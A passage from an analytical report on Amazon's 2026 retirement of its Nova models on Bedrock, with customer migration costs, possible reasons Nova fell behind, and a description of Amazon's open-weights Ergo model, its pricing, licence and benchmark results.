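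AWS's lifecycle schedule for November has no entry for Omni either. The promise to keep a model on Bedrock for 12 months applies from its launch, so Amazon probably did not think it had to give notice for a preview. Amazon does not appear to have said whether Forge customers with early access to Omni could still use it.

### A Premier customer, from notice to shutdown

Suppose a US insurer used Premier to answer customers' questions, with the million requests a month from the earlier examples. It paid AWS $5,000 a month. If it followed the process in AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, its year would have gone roughly like this:

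1. **March 13:** AWS notifies the insurer by email and through alerts in its AWS account. By default, the emails go to the account's main address and its operations, security and billing contacts. The developers who built the tool may not see them.
2. **March 18:** AWS publishes a migration guide that recommends Nova 2 Lite.
3. **April and May:** The insurer sends a copy of each request to Nova 2 Lite but shows customers only Premier's answers. This lets its staff compare the models without risk to customers. Running both costs $5,800 a month if Nova 2 Lite's reasoning is off.
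4. **June to August:** The insurer rewrites prompts that work badly with the new model and checks that its account's usage limits are high enough. It then moves customers over in stages. If something goes wrong, it can switch back to Premier.
5. **September 14:** Premier reaches its end of life, and requests that still name it start to fail. The insurer can no longer switch back.

Software that calls Reel now receives the error message "This model version has reached the end of its life", according to AWS's *Nova Reel*. An insurer that missed the notices would probably have found out when its tool stopped answering customers.

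Waiting until the deadline was also expensive. If Nova 2 Lite could do the job without reasoning, switching from Premier would have saved the insurer $4,200 a month, or about $23,000 from the start of April to mid-September.

Customers who had used Premier to train smaller models were in a better position. Their distilled versions of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro were based on models that AWS still sold, so they should have continued to work. But these customers could no longer use Premier to produce new training examples. In October, Amazon suggested using Nova Pro for this, although Premier had scored higher on nearly every test.

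### AWS's advice to move to Nova 2 Lite

The March guide, which AWS News Feed carried, called Nova 2 Lite a "direct upgrade" for Nova Lite customers and also recommended it to Nova Pro customers. It advised Premier customers to consider the model, especially for AI agents and work with software tools.

Only Premier customers had to switch, because Lite and Pro were not Legacy models. The table shows how switching to Nova 2 Lite would change the cost of handling a million customer service requests a month. The last column shows how much reasoning Nova 2 Lite could do per request before it cost as much as the old model.

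| Old model | Monthly cost before | On Nova 2 Lite, reasoning off | Reasoning tokens at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | $108 | $800 | Always costs more |
| Nova Pro | $1,440 | $800 | 256 |
| Nova Premier | $5,000 | $800 | 1,680 |

For Nova Pro, the calculation is

($0.00144 − $0.00080) ÷ $0.0000025 = 256 tokens

The first two figures are the costs of one request on each model, and the last is Nova 2 Lite's price per output token. AWS advised Pro and Premier customers to test the new model with reasoning turned on. With a limit of 256 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, many Pro customers who followed this advice would have paid more.

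Customers paid for the reasoning but could not read it, because Bedrock replaced it with the word "REDACTED". At the highest effort setting, they could not set a maximum output length, so they had no direct way to cap the cost of a request. Software that had set this limit for an older model would get an error until a developer removed the limit.

Extended thinking could also cause timeouts, because a request can take up to 60 minutes and AWS's standard Python software stops waiting after 60 seconds unless the developer changes a setting. Without extended thinking, migrating could be as simple as changing the model's name in the code.

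Judging by its specifications and test scores, Nova 2 Lite was a good replacement for Premier, despite being a small model. It scored higher in science and mathematics, could write up to about 65,000 tokens in one response, compared with 25,000 for Premier, and was available in Europe and Japan as well as the United States.

In March, AWS encouraged Pro customers to switch, but Amazon's October guide described Nova Pro as its "most capable multimodal model". The March advice fits Amazon's own test scores better, since Nova 2 Lite had scored far higher than Pro on graduate-level science.

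Customers who moved to Nova 2 Lite could expect to keep it until at least mid-2027. AWS had promised not to remove it before December 2, 2026, and had set no end-of-life date by early November. Because AWS gave six months' notice before retiring a model, a retirement announced in December could not take effect before June 2027.

### What could Canvas and Reel users do?

Customers who wanted to stay on Bedrock had to use another company's image or video models. AWS's page for Reel directs them to the general catalogue, without recommending a replacement. Omni made better pictures than Canvas and could have replaced it, but Amazon never made it generally available.

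For images, the catalogue offered a range of models from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Between them, they covered most of what Canvas did:

| Job in Canvas | Closest Stability AI models on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Making a new image from text | Stable Image Core, Stable Image Ultra, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
| Replacing or removing an object | Inpaint, Search and Replace, Erase Object |
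| Extending a picture | Outpaint |
| Removing a background | Remove Background |
| Keeping the layout of a reference image | Control Structure |
| Virtual try-on | None |

A customer who used several Canvas features would have had to connect its software to several models. Image quality was probably a smaller concern, because Canvas had barely beaten Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at following prompts in Amazon's own tests.

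Companies that had fine-tuned Canvas to match their brand's style lost more. A fine-tuned model depends on its base model, so theirs presumably stopped working when Canvas did. They would still have their training pictures but would need another model to train on them.

The only video generator in the catalogue besides Reel was Luma AI's Ray2, which had been on Bedrock since January 2025 and was almost as old as Reel. Like Reel, it could make a video from a still picture, a feature that AWS added in July 2025 and offered from Oregon (*Image-to-video generation support for Luma AI's Ray2 now in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). If that was still the only location in 2026, customers who had used Reel in Ireland or Tokyo would have had to send their pictures to the United States. Customers willing to leave Bedrock had better choices, such as Google's Veo 3.1 Lite, which cost the same as Reel and added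 sound.

Amazon therefore kept its promise of clear migration paths for Premier and Sonic, but such paths were hard to find for Canvas and Reel. AWS may have helped large customers privately. It has not said how many companies used any of the retired models, though Amazon's October guide gives a figure of more than 50,000 customers for the whole Nova family.

### Did Premier end on time?

Premier almost certainly ended on schedule, although AWS's records are inconsistent. On September 23, nine days after the end-of-life date, the model card still listed it as Legacy. In early November, AWS still did not include Premier among the models it had removed.

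That omission is weak evidence that Premier was still available, because the list also left out Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Titan Image Generator v2, which had all passed their end-of-life dates months earlier. Premier was also missing from AWS's separate list of upcoming retirements, where it should have appeared if AWS had postponed its retirement. A few customers may have kept access through private arrangements, which AWS's rules allow.

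Premier's model card also lists contradictory retirement dates. It gives the end-of-life date as September 14, 2026, but also as "no sooner than" October 31, 2026. If the later date is correct, AWS retired Premier at least 47 days too early.

AWS probably made the mistake by adding its 12-month minimum to the wrong launch date on the card. AWS announced the model's launch in April 2025, so customers had it for more than 16 months and AWS kept to its policy.

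### How Claude and Llama users fared

Retirements like these are routine on Bedrock. On September 30, the day it retired Canvas and Reel, AWS gave Legacy status to 26 models from nine other companies. The table compares Nova with some Claude and Llama models that AWS retired in 2026. The Claude and Llama launch dates come from AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, and the retirement dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from AWS's *模型生命周期*.

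| Model | Months on Bedrock | Months of notice | Newer model from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12 | 8 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 | 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| **Nova Premier** | 16 | 6 | Nova 2 Lite, a smaller model |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| **Nova Sonic** | 17 | 6 | Nova 2 Sonic |
| Llama 3.2 | 21 | 6 | Llama 4 |
| **Nova Canvas and Reel 1.0** | 22 | 6 | None |

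Nova Premier's early retirement was not unusual. Claude Opus 4, also its developer's top model at launch, was available for only nine days longer than AWS's 12-month minimum. Nova customers avoided the scheduled extended-access phase, during which Anthropic could raise the price of Claude Sonnet 4 from July 14 and Meta could raise the price of Llama 3.2 from April 7.

The main difference was that Anthropic offered customers a newer model of the same class to replace each retired Claude model in the table, while ordinary customers could not buy Nova 2 Pro, Premier's natural successor.

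The 26 models that became Legacy on September 30 included Meta's Llama 4 and every older Llama model still in use in AWS's main regions, all with an end-of-life date of March 30, 2027. Unless Meta adds a new model, Llama users, like Canvas and Reel users, will have to switch to another company's models to stay on Bedrock.

Some Claude customers had much less warning than Nova customers. In Zurich and São Paulo, AWS moved Claude 3 Haiku to Legacy status on October 13 and planned to retire it on November 13, 31 days later. AWS does not explain in its schedule why these customers did not get the usual six months. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS may give either six months' or 45 days' notice, so customers choosing a replacement need to check which applies.

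## Why did Nova fall behind?

Nova probably fell behind because Amazon was slow to build reasoning models and spread its staff and computing power over too many kinds of model. Amazon also stood to make so much money from hosting Anthropic, and later OpenAI, that it could do without a strong flagship model. Most of the departures and layoffs came too late to have caused the problem, and there is little evidence that Amazon's own chips caused it. Amazon presented the model cuts as routine changes to its range, which is believable for some of the models but not all.

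Much of the inside account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Business Insider for its report of July 28, 2026. Reuters, The Next Web, PYMNTS and eWeek all repeated that report, so the number of articles doesn't show how well supported the account is.

### The AGI organisation from 2023 to 2026

After setting up the AGI organisation under Prasad in 2023, Amazon brought in people from two startups. In 2024 it hired the team behind the robotics company Covariant, including co-founder Pieter Abbeel, a professor at UC Berkeley. That December it founded the AGI Lab in San Francisco with a core of several dozen people from Adept, including Adept's chief executive, David Luan. The lab worked on AI agents and built Nova Act, the browser agent.

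Jassy reorganised all this on December 17, 2025, two weeks after the launch of Nova 2. In a published memo, he put the AGI organisation, chip development and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who had been at Amazon for 27 years and had run its data centres. Abbeel took over frontier model research, which Jassy described as "the team that builds the base model", meaning the pretrained one. The team became known as Frontier Model Research (FMR) and later built Ergo. Jassy also announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year.

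Luan left in February 2026. In July, Amazon cut jobs across the AGI organisation and closed its San Francisco site. The AGI Lab had about 80 people at its peak, according to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire, and more than a dozen of those who had come from Adept had already left. Amazon confirmed the closure but did not say how many jobs it was cutting. eWeek reported that the cuts included roles in model customisation, post-training and data services.

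### Too many models at once

According to 李's account of what Business Insider's sources said, Amazon had worked on text, image and video models side by side, but DeSantis wanted to put its engineers and computing power into a few frontier models instead. Amazon has not publicly criticised the earlier strategy, and Jassy praised Prasad warmly in his memo.

Public evidence supports at least part of this explanation. Jassy credited Prasad with building twelve foundation models in two years. Prasad's team was also heavily involved in building the new Alexa, which Amazon had announced in September 2023 but still not released in December 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. When Amazon cut jobs in July 2026, a spokesperson came close to admitting that the company had been trying to do too much. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon cuts jobs within its artificial general intelligence unit*, the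 spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon was "sharpening our focus" so that it could "move faster on what counts".

Simply counting the models exaggerates the problem, because small ones need much less computing power. A common approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If Nova Micro had one-fiftieth of Premier's parameters and Amazon trained both on the same number of tokens, Micro would have needed 2% as much computation to train. Amazon did not publish these numbers, so the real ratio is unknown. Canvas, Reel and Omni probably diverted more resources from the flagship text models than Micro did, since they needed different data and specialists.

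OpenAI and Google also built image, video and speech models and stayed at the frontier, so building a wide range of models is a handicap mainly for a company that is short of researchers or chips. Amazon owns an enormous number of chips but rents most of them out. In October 2026, Jassy told investors that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. If demand was similar while Amazon was training Nova, it could have rented out the chips it used for training.

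### A late start, and reasoning a year late

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, three years before Amazon created its AGI organisation. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* says the leading companies have a "multi-year head start" and asks whether Amazon's chips and data can overcome it.

Amazon released its first reasoning models, the Nova 2 family, almost exactly a year after OpenAI released the full o1. Reasoning produced two-thirds of Nova 2 Pro's improvement over Nova Premier, so this delay is the best explanation for Premier's weak position.

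A company that starts late can still catch up. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, more than ten months before Nova 2. Amazon had far more money than DeepSeek and had released its Titan models in 2023.

The gap widened again in early 2026, when Amazon already had a reasoning model but released no stronger one. Being late doesn't explain this either, so something else must have slowed Amazon down by then.

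### Departures and layoffs

Turnover could explain part of that slowdown. In the first seven months of 2026, Amazon's model builders adjusted to a new senior executive, lost the head of the AGI Lab and then went through layoffs. These changes probably slowed their work, although nobody outside Amazon can say by how many months.

Leadership turnover cannot explain the first two years, because Prasad ran the AGI organisation from its creation until after the launch of Nova 2. Nova Pro, Premier and Nova 2 Pro all trailed the leading models under him. Nova's weak position is at least as likely to have led to the reorganisation as to have resulted from it. Jassy gave different reasons for the reorganisation, writing that the new technologies had reached an "inflection point" and that Amazon would gain from developing models, chips and cloud software together.

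Luan left two months after the reorganisation that moved the work to DeSantis. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* reverses that order, which makes the move look like a response to losing both leaders. Luan wrote on LinkedIn that there was "incredible work to be done at Amazon" but that, "with AGI so close", he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving*). People rarely criticise their employer in such a post, so it is weak evidence of conditions inside Amazon.

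Amazon kept Nova Act even though the AGI Lab, which developed it, lost its leader, many of its original staff and finally its office. The products that Amazon cut back, such as Canvas and Premier, did not come from the lab, so the lab is a poor example of staff turnover ending a product.

It is also unclear whether the July layoffs affected the people who built Nova's base models. The blogger ndurner relayed a claim that Amazon had laid off pretraining staff, which could have meant the end of Nova. But the roles eWeek listed involve stages after pretraining, and GeekWire reported that frontier model research would continue under Abbeel.

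### The income from Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon could do well in AI without a good model of its own because it owned shares in two of the leading developers and rented them the computers they needed. The table shows the terms Amazon announced with Anthropic in April 2026 and with OpenAI earlier that year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment, without conditions | $13 billion | $15 billion |
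| Further investment, if conditions are met | Up to $20 billion | $35 billion |
| Promised spending on AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | $138 billion, including $100 billion over eight years |
| Computing capacity on Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |

The $13 billion for Anthropic is the $8 billion Amazon had already invested plus the $5 billion it added in April. OpenAI's $138 billion is an existing $38 billion contract plus the $100 billion extension.

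If Anthropic and OpenAI spread their spending evenly, Anthropic would pay AWS at least $10 billion a year, and OpenAI would pay $12.5 billion under the extension alone. Together that is 12% of the $184 billion in annualized revenue that Amazon reported for AWS in the third quarter of 2026, and about 65 times the earlier rough estimate of $346 million for what 20,000 companies might have spent on Nova Pro. AWS's operating margin that quarter was 39%, based on figures in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). At that margin, the two contracts would produce about $8.7 billion a year in operating profit, though customers this large have probably negotiated lower prices.

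Amazon's Anthropic shares also rose in value. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on them in the third quarter of 2025, and The Next Web put the gain for the first quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

Several commentators think this business matters more to Amazon than its own models. The Next Web called AWS "the landlord for much of the industry". PYMNTS's *Amazon Narrows AI Ambitions as Retail Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) argues that Amazon doesn't need the most celebrated model if other companies rent its computers. TIME's *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters* adds that Amazon uses Anthropic to show what its data centres can do, and that Anthropic pays much of Amazon's investment back as rent.

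The partnerships also reduced Amazon's need for Nova. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS by April 2026, so Amazon already had a strong model to sell for difficult work. OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products, and those products had been among the main reasons for building Nova. Amazon said OpenAI's models would complement Nova.

Amazon's incentives make a lack of urgency plausible, but there is no public evidence that executives held back money or chips from Nova because Anthropic was doing well. Amazon invested in OpenAI after both generations of Nova had launched, so only the Anthropic partnership and a smaller OpenAI contract could have affected how Amazon built them.

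Google doesn't fit this explanation well. It has pledged up to $40 billion to Anthropic, according to The Next Web, yet its own Gemini models still compete at the frontier. Google probably had more to lose than Amazon from falling behind, because people can use a chatbot instead of its search engine, while a customer who chooses Claude over Nova may still pay AWS.

Amazon's behaviour in 2026 is harder to reconcile with indifference. It made frontier research a top priority that year, according to Business Insider's sources, while also signing its biggest contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. The contracts may have contributed to that decision, since depending on two suppliers for its best models gave Amazon good reason to want a third option.

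### Did Amazon's chips slow the work?

Almost all AI developers know how to program Nvidia's chips, which use software called CUDA. Moving to Amazon's Trainium chips means rewriting and retesting code, and small differences can spoil an expensive training run.

Outside companies found this off-putting. According to a Business Insider report republished by Entrepreneur, an internal Amazon document described companies that would not "even consider" Trainium for training as things stood. Snowflake, a large AWS customer, trained its Arctic model on Nvidia chips instead. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said his team's familiarity with CUDA made it hard to switch.

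Amazon's own researchers may have had similar trouble, and checking that the first Nova models performed equally well on both kinds of chip must have taken extra work. But nothing in Amazon's technical reports suggests that this delayed a model, and neither DeSantis nor Business Insider's sources blamed the chips in their published remarks.

Anthropic trained Claude on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million of Amazon's second-generation Trainium2 chips. This is strong evidence that a frontier model could be built with Trainium, but it does not show that the less powerful first-generation chips Amazon used for the original Nova models were adequate.

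A shortage of Trainium chips is a more plausible explanation than poor chip quality. Amazon built one of the largest AI clusters in the world, and Anthropic used it. If Nova's researchers had far fewer chips, Nova could have fallen behind even if the chips were good. Amazon has not disclosed how many chips Nova's researchers had.

Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon has since optimised Ergo to run on its own chips. Running a model is different from training one, but Amazon probably would not have done this if it thought its chips had held Nova back.

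### Was this ordinary pruning?

Amazon denied that it was retreating. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we continually evolve our model lineup based on what customers need", and that Amazon was still investing in the Nova models that customers relied on. In a statement to PYMNTS, published in *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026), the company compared this to managing any range of AI models.

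One view is that Nova never fell behind in a way that mattered, because Amazon had set out to supply cheap, useful models to cloud customers. Ben Thompson suggested much the same at the launch, and Prasad was still making a version of the argument a year later. "I want real-world utility. None of these benchmarks are real," he said in Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025). He thought benchmarks would be fair only if every company used the same training data and never saw the test questions in advance.

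PYMNTS gave the most sympathetic outside interpretation of the cuts, saying they looked like "capital discipline". In its view, Amazon was leaving the most expensive and least defensible part of AI to others and concentrating on cloud computing, retail, advertising and logistics.

The argument holds for the first Micro and Lite, which were cheap, useful and still on sale in late 2026. It also holds for the retirement of the original Sonic, which Nova 2 Sonic replaced. Retirements after a year or two are common on Bedrock.

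Ordinary pruning, which removes old products that have replacements, explains the other models much less well. Amazon reportedly cut back Omni less than eight months after announcing it and before most customers could use it. Canvas and Reel had no successors on general sale. Nova 2 also had no price advantage, since Lite and Pro cost the same as Google's and OpenAI's equivalents. The Next Web wrote that the Nova models had "proved expensive to run for the value they returned", though it gave no source or figures.

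Amazon's own conduct is the main evidence against the view that it was content to sell cheap models. On the day that Prasad dismissed benchmarks, Amazon published counts of the tests on which Nova 2 had matched or beaten its rivals. DeSantis later conceded that Amazon's models trailed on the most demanding work, and he said the company aimed to build one of the "most capable intelligent models out there", according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*. That aim also conflicts with PYMNTS's claim that Amazon was leaving the most expensive part of AI, because training a frontier model is about the most expensive thing an AI company does.

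### Which explanations fit what Amazon kept and dropped?

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for Amazon's choices in 2026. "Neutral" means the explanation gives no reason to expect either outcome.

| Explanation | Small models kept | Premier and Omni dropped | Canvas and Reel dropped | More effort on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many models | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
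| Late start | Neutral | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
| Staff turnover | Neutral | Partly fits | Partly fits | Neutral |
| Income from hosting | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Conflicts |
| Amazon's own chips | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ordinary pruning | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | Conflicts |

The explanation that Amazon had too many models fits every column of the table. If Amazon was short of researchers and chips, it made sense to stop work on images and video, keep small models that cost little to maintain, and start again on a single flagship. Income from hosting explains the split between small and large models equally well, because Amazon needed a cheap model for jobs with millions of requests and could sell Claude for harder jobs. But hosting income doesn't obviously explain why Amazon would build another frontier model, unless it wanted to depend less on its partners.

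The cuts are weaker evidence than they seem that Nova fell behind because Amazon had too many models. DeSantis made them because, according to Business Insider's sources, he wanted a narrower focus. They are therefore good evidence of what he believed, but he would have made the same cuts if he was wrong and Nova had fallen behind for some other reason, such as a poor training method.

Nova probably fell behind for a combination of reasons. Amazon started late and had to catch up, but it had fewer people and chips for this because it was developing a wide range of models. Meanwhile, the Anthropic partnership let AWS keep growing.

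### What would settle the question?

The most useful internal record would be a breakdown of computing power and staff by model from 2023 to 2025. Amazon's wide range of models cannot have done much harm if Premier and Nova 2 Pro received 80% of both, but it probably did a lot if those two received 30%. Comparing the breakdown with the number of chips that AWS rented to Anthropic would show whether Nova was competing with Amazon's best customer for capacity.

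The theory about chips could be tested with engineering logs, which would show how often training runs failed on Trainium and on Nvidia hardware, and how many weeks Amazon's researchers spent moving code between the two. Planning documents from 2024 would show when Amazon began work on reasoning, and whether it left reasoning out of Premier by choice or tried to add it and failed.

We would need to know Amazon's goals for Premier and Omni before their launch, and how well each sold, to judge whether retiring them was routine pruning of its lineup. Premier's retirement was a failure if executives expected the model to compete with Claude and GPT, but not if Amazon planned it as a temporary teacher for smaller models.

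Ergo offers a partial test of whether a lack of focus held Nova back. Amazon built it with the same partners and its own chips, but with a team concentrating on one main model. Amazon reported that Ergo scored 65.4% on its in-house software engineering test, ahead of every open-weights model it tried but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3%. This suggests that focus helped but was not enough to catch the leaders within a year. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon had also changed the leadership and had another year to learn from its rivals.

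## What did Amazon build instead?

Amazon built Ergo, a large language model for writing software and for agents that carry out long jobs on their own. Frontier Model Research released it at re:Invent on December 1, 2026. Ergo has open weights, so anyone can download and run it without AWS, which was never possible with Nova. It costs much less than Premier did and is almost certainly more capable. However, it handles only text, and it trails both the best closed models and a Chinese open model.

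Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, called Ergo the first model from a new "production line". *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) reports that Amazon began building the line about 11 months earlier. That was soon after Abbeel took over the company's base models.

### How a mixture of experts works

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them, or 5%, on each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters on every token. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

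TrustList's *Ergo* gives the numbers as 256 experts, of which eight work on any one token, plus a shared expert that works on all of them. In the usual version of the design, each of these layers works as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, x, that represents its meaning in context.
2. A small network called the router scores all 256 experts for that token and picks the eight with the highest scores.
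3. Those eight experts and the shared expert each process x.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

As a formula, this is

output = shared expert(x) + sum over the eight chosen experts of (weight × expert(x))

The next token may go to a different set of eight experts. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because training determines which tokens the router sends to each expert, and the split rarely matches human subjects such as law or chemistry.

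These numbers allow a rough estimate of how Ergo's parameters are divided. If all 256 experts are the same size, then

always used + in the 256 experts = 1,100 billion

always used + (8 ÷ 256) × in the 256 experts = 55 billion

The solution is about 21 billion parameters that are used for every token and 1,079 billion in the experts, of which about 34 billion are used for any one token.

The design needs about one-twentieth of the computation of a dense model of the same size. It does not reduce memory use in the same way. The next token might require any of the experts, so the computer has to keep all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory.

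### Price and speed

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens, 60% less than Premier, and $3 per million output tokens, 76% less. The table uses the earlier example of a million customer service requests a month and leaves out any reasoning tokens.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $800 |
| Nova Pro | $0.80 | $3.20 | $1,440 |
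| **Ergo** | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1,600 |
| Nova 2 Pro (preview) | $1.25 | $10.00 | $3,250 |
| Nova Premier | $2.50 | $12.50 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $8,000 |

Ergo is a reasoning model, though, and customers pay for its reasoning as output. Once it writes about 1,130 tokens of reasoning per request, it costs as much as Premier did, and a hard request can easily use more. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien describes running Ergo as an agent for his podcast. One step, a review of writing style, used 4,749 output tokens to produce about 300 visible ones.

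Peter DeSantis told the conference that Ergo's price was not a promotion and was "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities", as Gillin (2026) reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. The cost comparison is true of closed models such as Opus 5.5, but not of Ergo's closest rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon put the average cost of a task on its own software engineering test at $1.41 for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi, a saving of about 10%. Ergo also solved more of the tasks, so its cost per solved task was 20% lower, at $2.16 compared with $2.70 for Kimi.

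AWS says Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock. Artificial Analysis measured Premier at 63 tokens a second. At those speeds, a 2,000-token reply would have taken Premier about 32 seconds and would take Ergo less than five.

A faster version, Turbo, reaches 2,200 tokens a second by dividing the work between two kinds of chip. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again for each one. Turbo uses Amazon's Trainium3 chip to process the prompt and a new chip with a lot of very fast built-in memory to write the reply. Turbo is in limited preview, and Amazon has not set a price for it.

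Speed matters most for agents, which write code, test it and try again, often dozens of times. Wood argued that a faster model can therefore solve harder problems in the same time. But an agent also spends time waiting for tests and web pages, and a faster model can lose its advantage by taking more steps. In Bien's trial, Ergo and Claude Opus 5.5 both finished in about 3.7 minutes, but Ergo made more calls and wrote 23% more tokens than Opus.

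### Downloading and running the weights

The weights come in three sizes. The full-precision version uses two bytes for each parameter and takes up 2.22 terabytes. The smallest stores most parameters in about four bits each, with some loss of precision, and takes up 626 gigabytes.

Even the smallest version needs data centre hardware. The instructions for SGLang, a program for running open models, list a minimum of four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s, according to Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Cornelißen also found that only a pre-release version of vLLM, a similar program, could run Ergo, and that llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, could not.

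Gupta (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that a server with eight suitable Nvidia chips sells for $400,000 to $500,000. On Bedrock, $400,000 would pay for 250 million of the customer service requests above, about 21 years' worth for the company in the example. Renting a server avoids the purchase, but Gupta cites a test by the site ComputingForGeeks in which running Ergo privately cost about twice the Bedrock price.

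Few companies will save money by running Ergo privately unless they keep the hardware busy day and night. The better reason to do it is control, since a hospital or a bank can then use Ergo without sending records to anyone else. European companies have another reason, because AWS offers Ergo in its EU regions only through a system that may send requests to data centres anywhere in the world.

Customers who don't want to buy a server can also choose another host. By December 3, nine companies offered Ergo, with prices starting 10% below Amazon's, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). If AWS removes Ergo from Bedrock, users can keep the same model by moving to another host or running their own copy, an option Premier's users never had.

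### What the licence allows

Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, which is generous but not open source. Companies may use the model commercially, change it, fine-tune it and sell the result, as long as they include the licence with every copy and follow Amazon's acceptable-use rules.

The main restriction is that companies that rent out access to Ergo need a separate contract with Amazon once their revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Cornelißen points out that the threshold includes the whole corporate group's revenue from any source, so a large company with a small hosting business would need a contract straight away. A company that only uses Ergo inside its own product, such as a support chat, does not need one.

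The acceptable use rules require human oversight, testing and notices to users when Ergo helps with consequential decisions in areas such as credit, medicine, hiring or law. Amazon also says it did not design or test the model for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so a company that builds a system for such a use does so at its own risk.

The licence has no rule on using Ergo's answers to train other models, which is how Premier was used as a teacher model. A company that wants to distil Ergo into a smaller model would be wise to ask Amazon first.

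### How Ergo scored

Amazon compared Ergo with seven other open-weights models and five closed ones on 12 tests. Three of the tests are Amazon's own and use real work from its businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon kept that data out of Ergo's training. The table shows seven of the 12 tests. Scores are percentages except for FrontierSWE v2 and AutomationBench-AA, which use their own scoring.

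| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | Amazon |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | Amazon |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | Amazon |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | Amazon for the open models, a public leaderboard for the closed ones |
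| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | Amazon, except for Opus 5.5 (public leaderboard) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | Amazon |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | Public leaderboard |

Ergo performed like a frontier model on only one of the coding tests, DeepSWE, where it beat both closed models in the table. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Ergo on FrontierSWE v2, and two to three times as high on Amazon's test of very long tasks. Amazon built Ergo for long tasks, so the gap on that test is probably the most important one in the table. Ergo was weaker still at scientific work, where GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high.

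According to Gillin, DeSantis told the conference that Ergo fell slightly short of the newest closed models but beat the best ones from a few months earlier. Amazon's results support the second claim better than the first. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.

Compared with open models, Ergo came first on all three of Amazon's own tests but on only one of the nine public tests. Kimi came first on the other eight. Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because no model could have trained on them, and public tests do tend to leak into training data. But Amazon's researchers presumably built Ergo with Amazon's kind of work in mind, and a model can be unusually good at one company's code without having seen the exact questions. Outside customers should probably give more weight to the public tests.

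Ergo's weakest result against other open models was on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of tasks from a range of occupations. It came sixth of eight, behind models including two American ones, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small. Amazon also left DeepSeek's models out of the comparison, as Cornelißen noted.

### Independent results in the first week

Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 on its Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests that the index now combines, which cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Amazon also reported results on versions of four of these tests, and Kimi beat Ergo on all four. In August, Artificial Analysis had estimated Nova 2 Pro's score at 14. It may have changed some of the tests since then, but the gap is so large that Ergo is almost certainly a big improvement on Nova.

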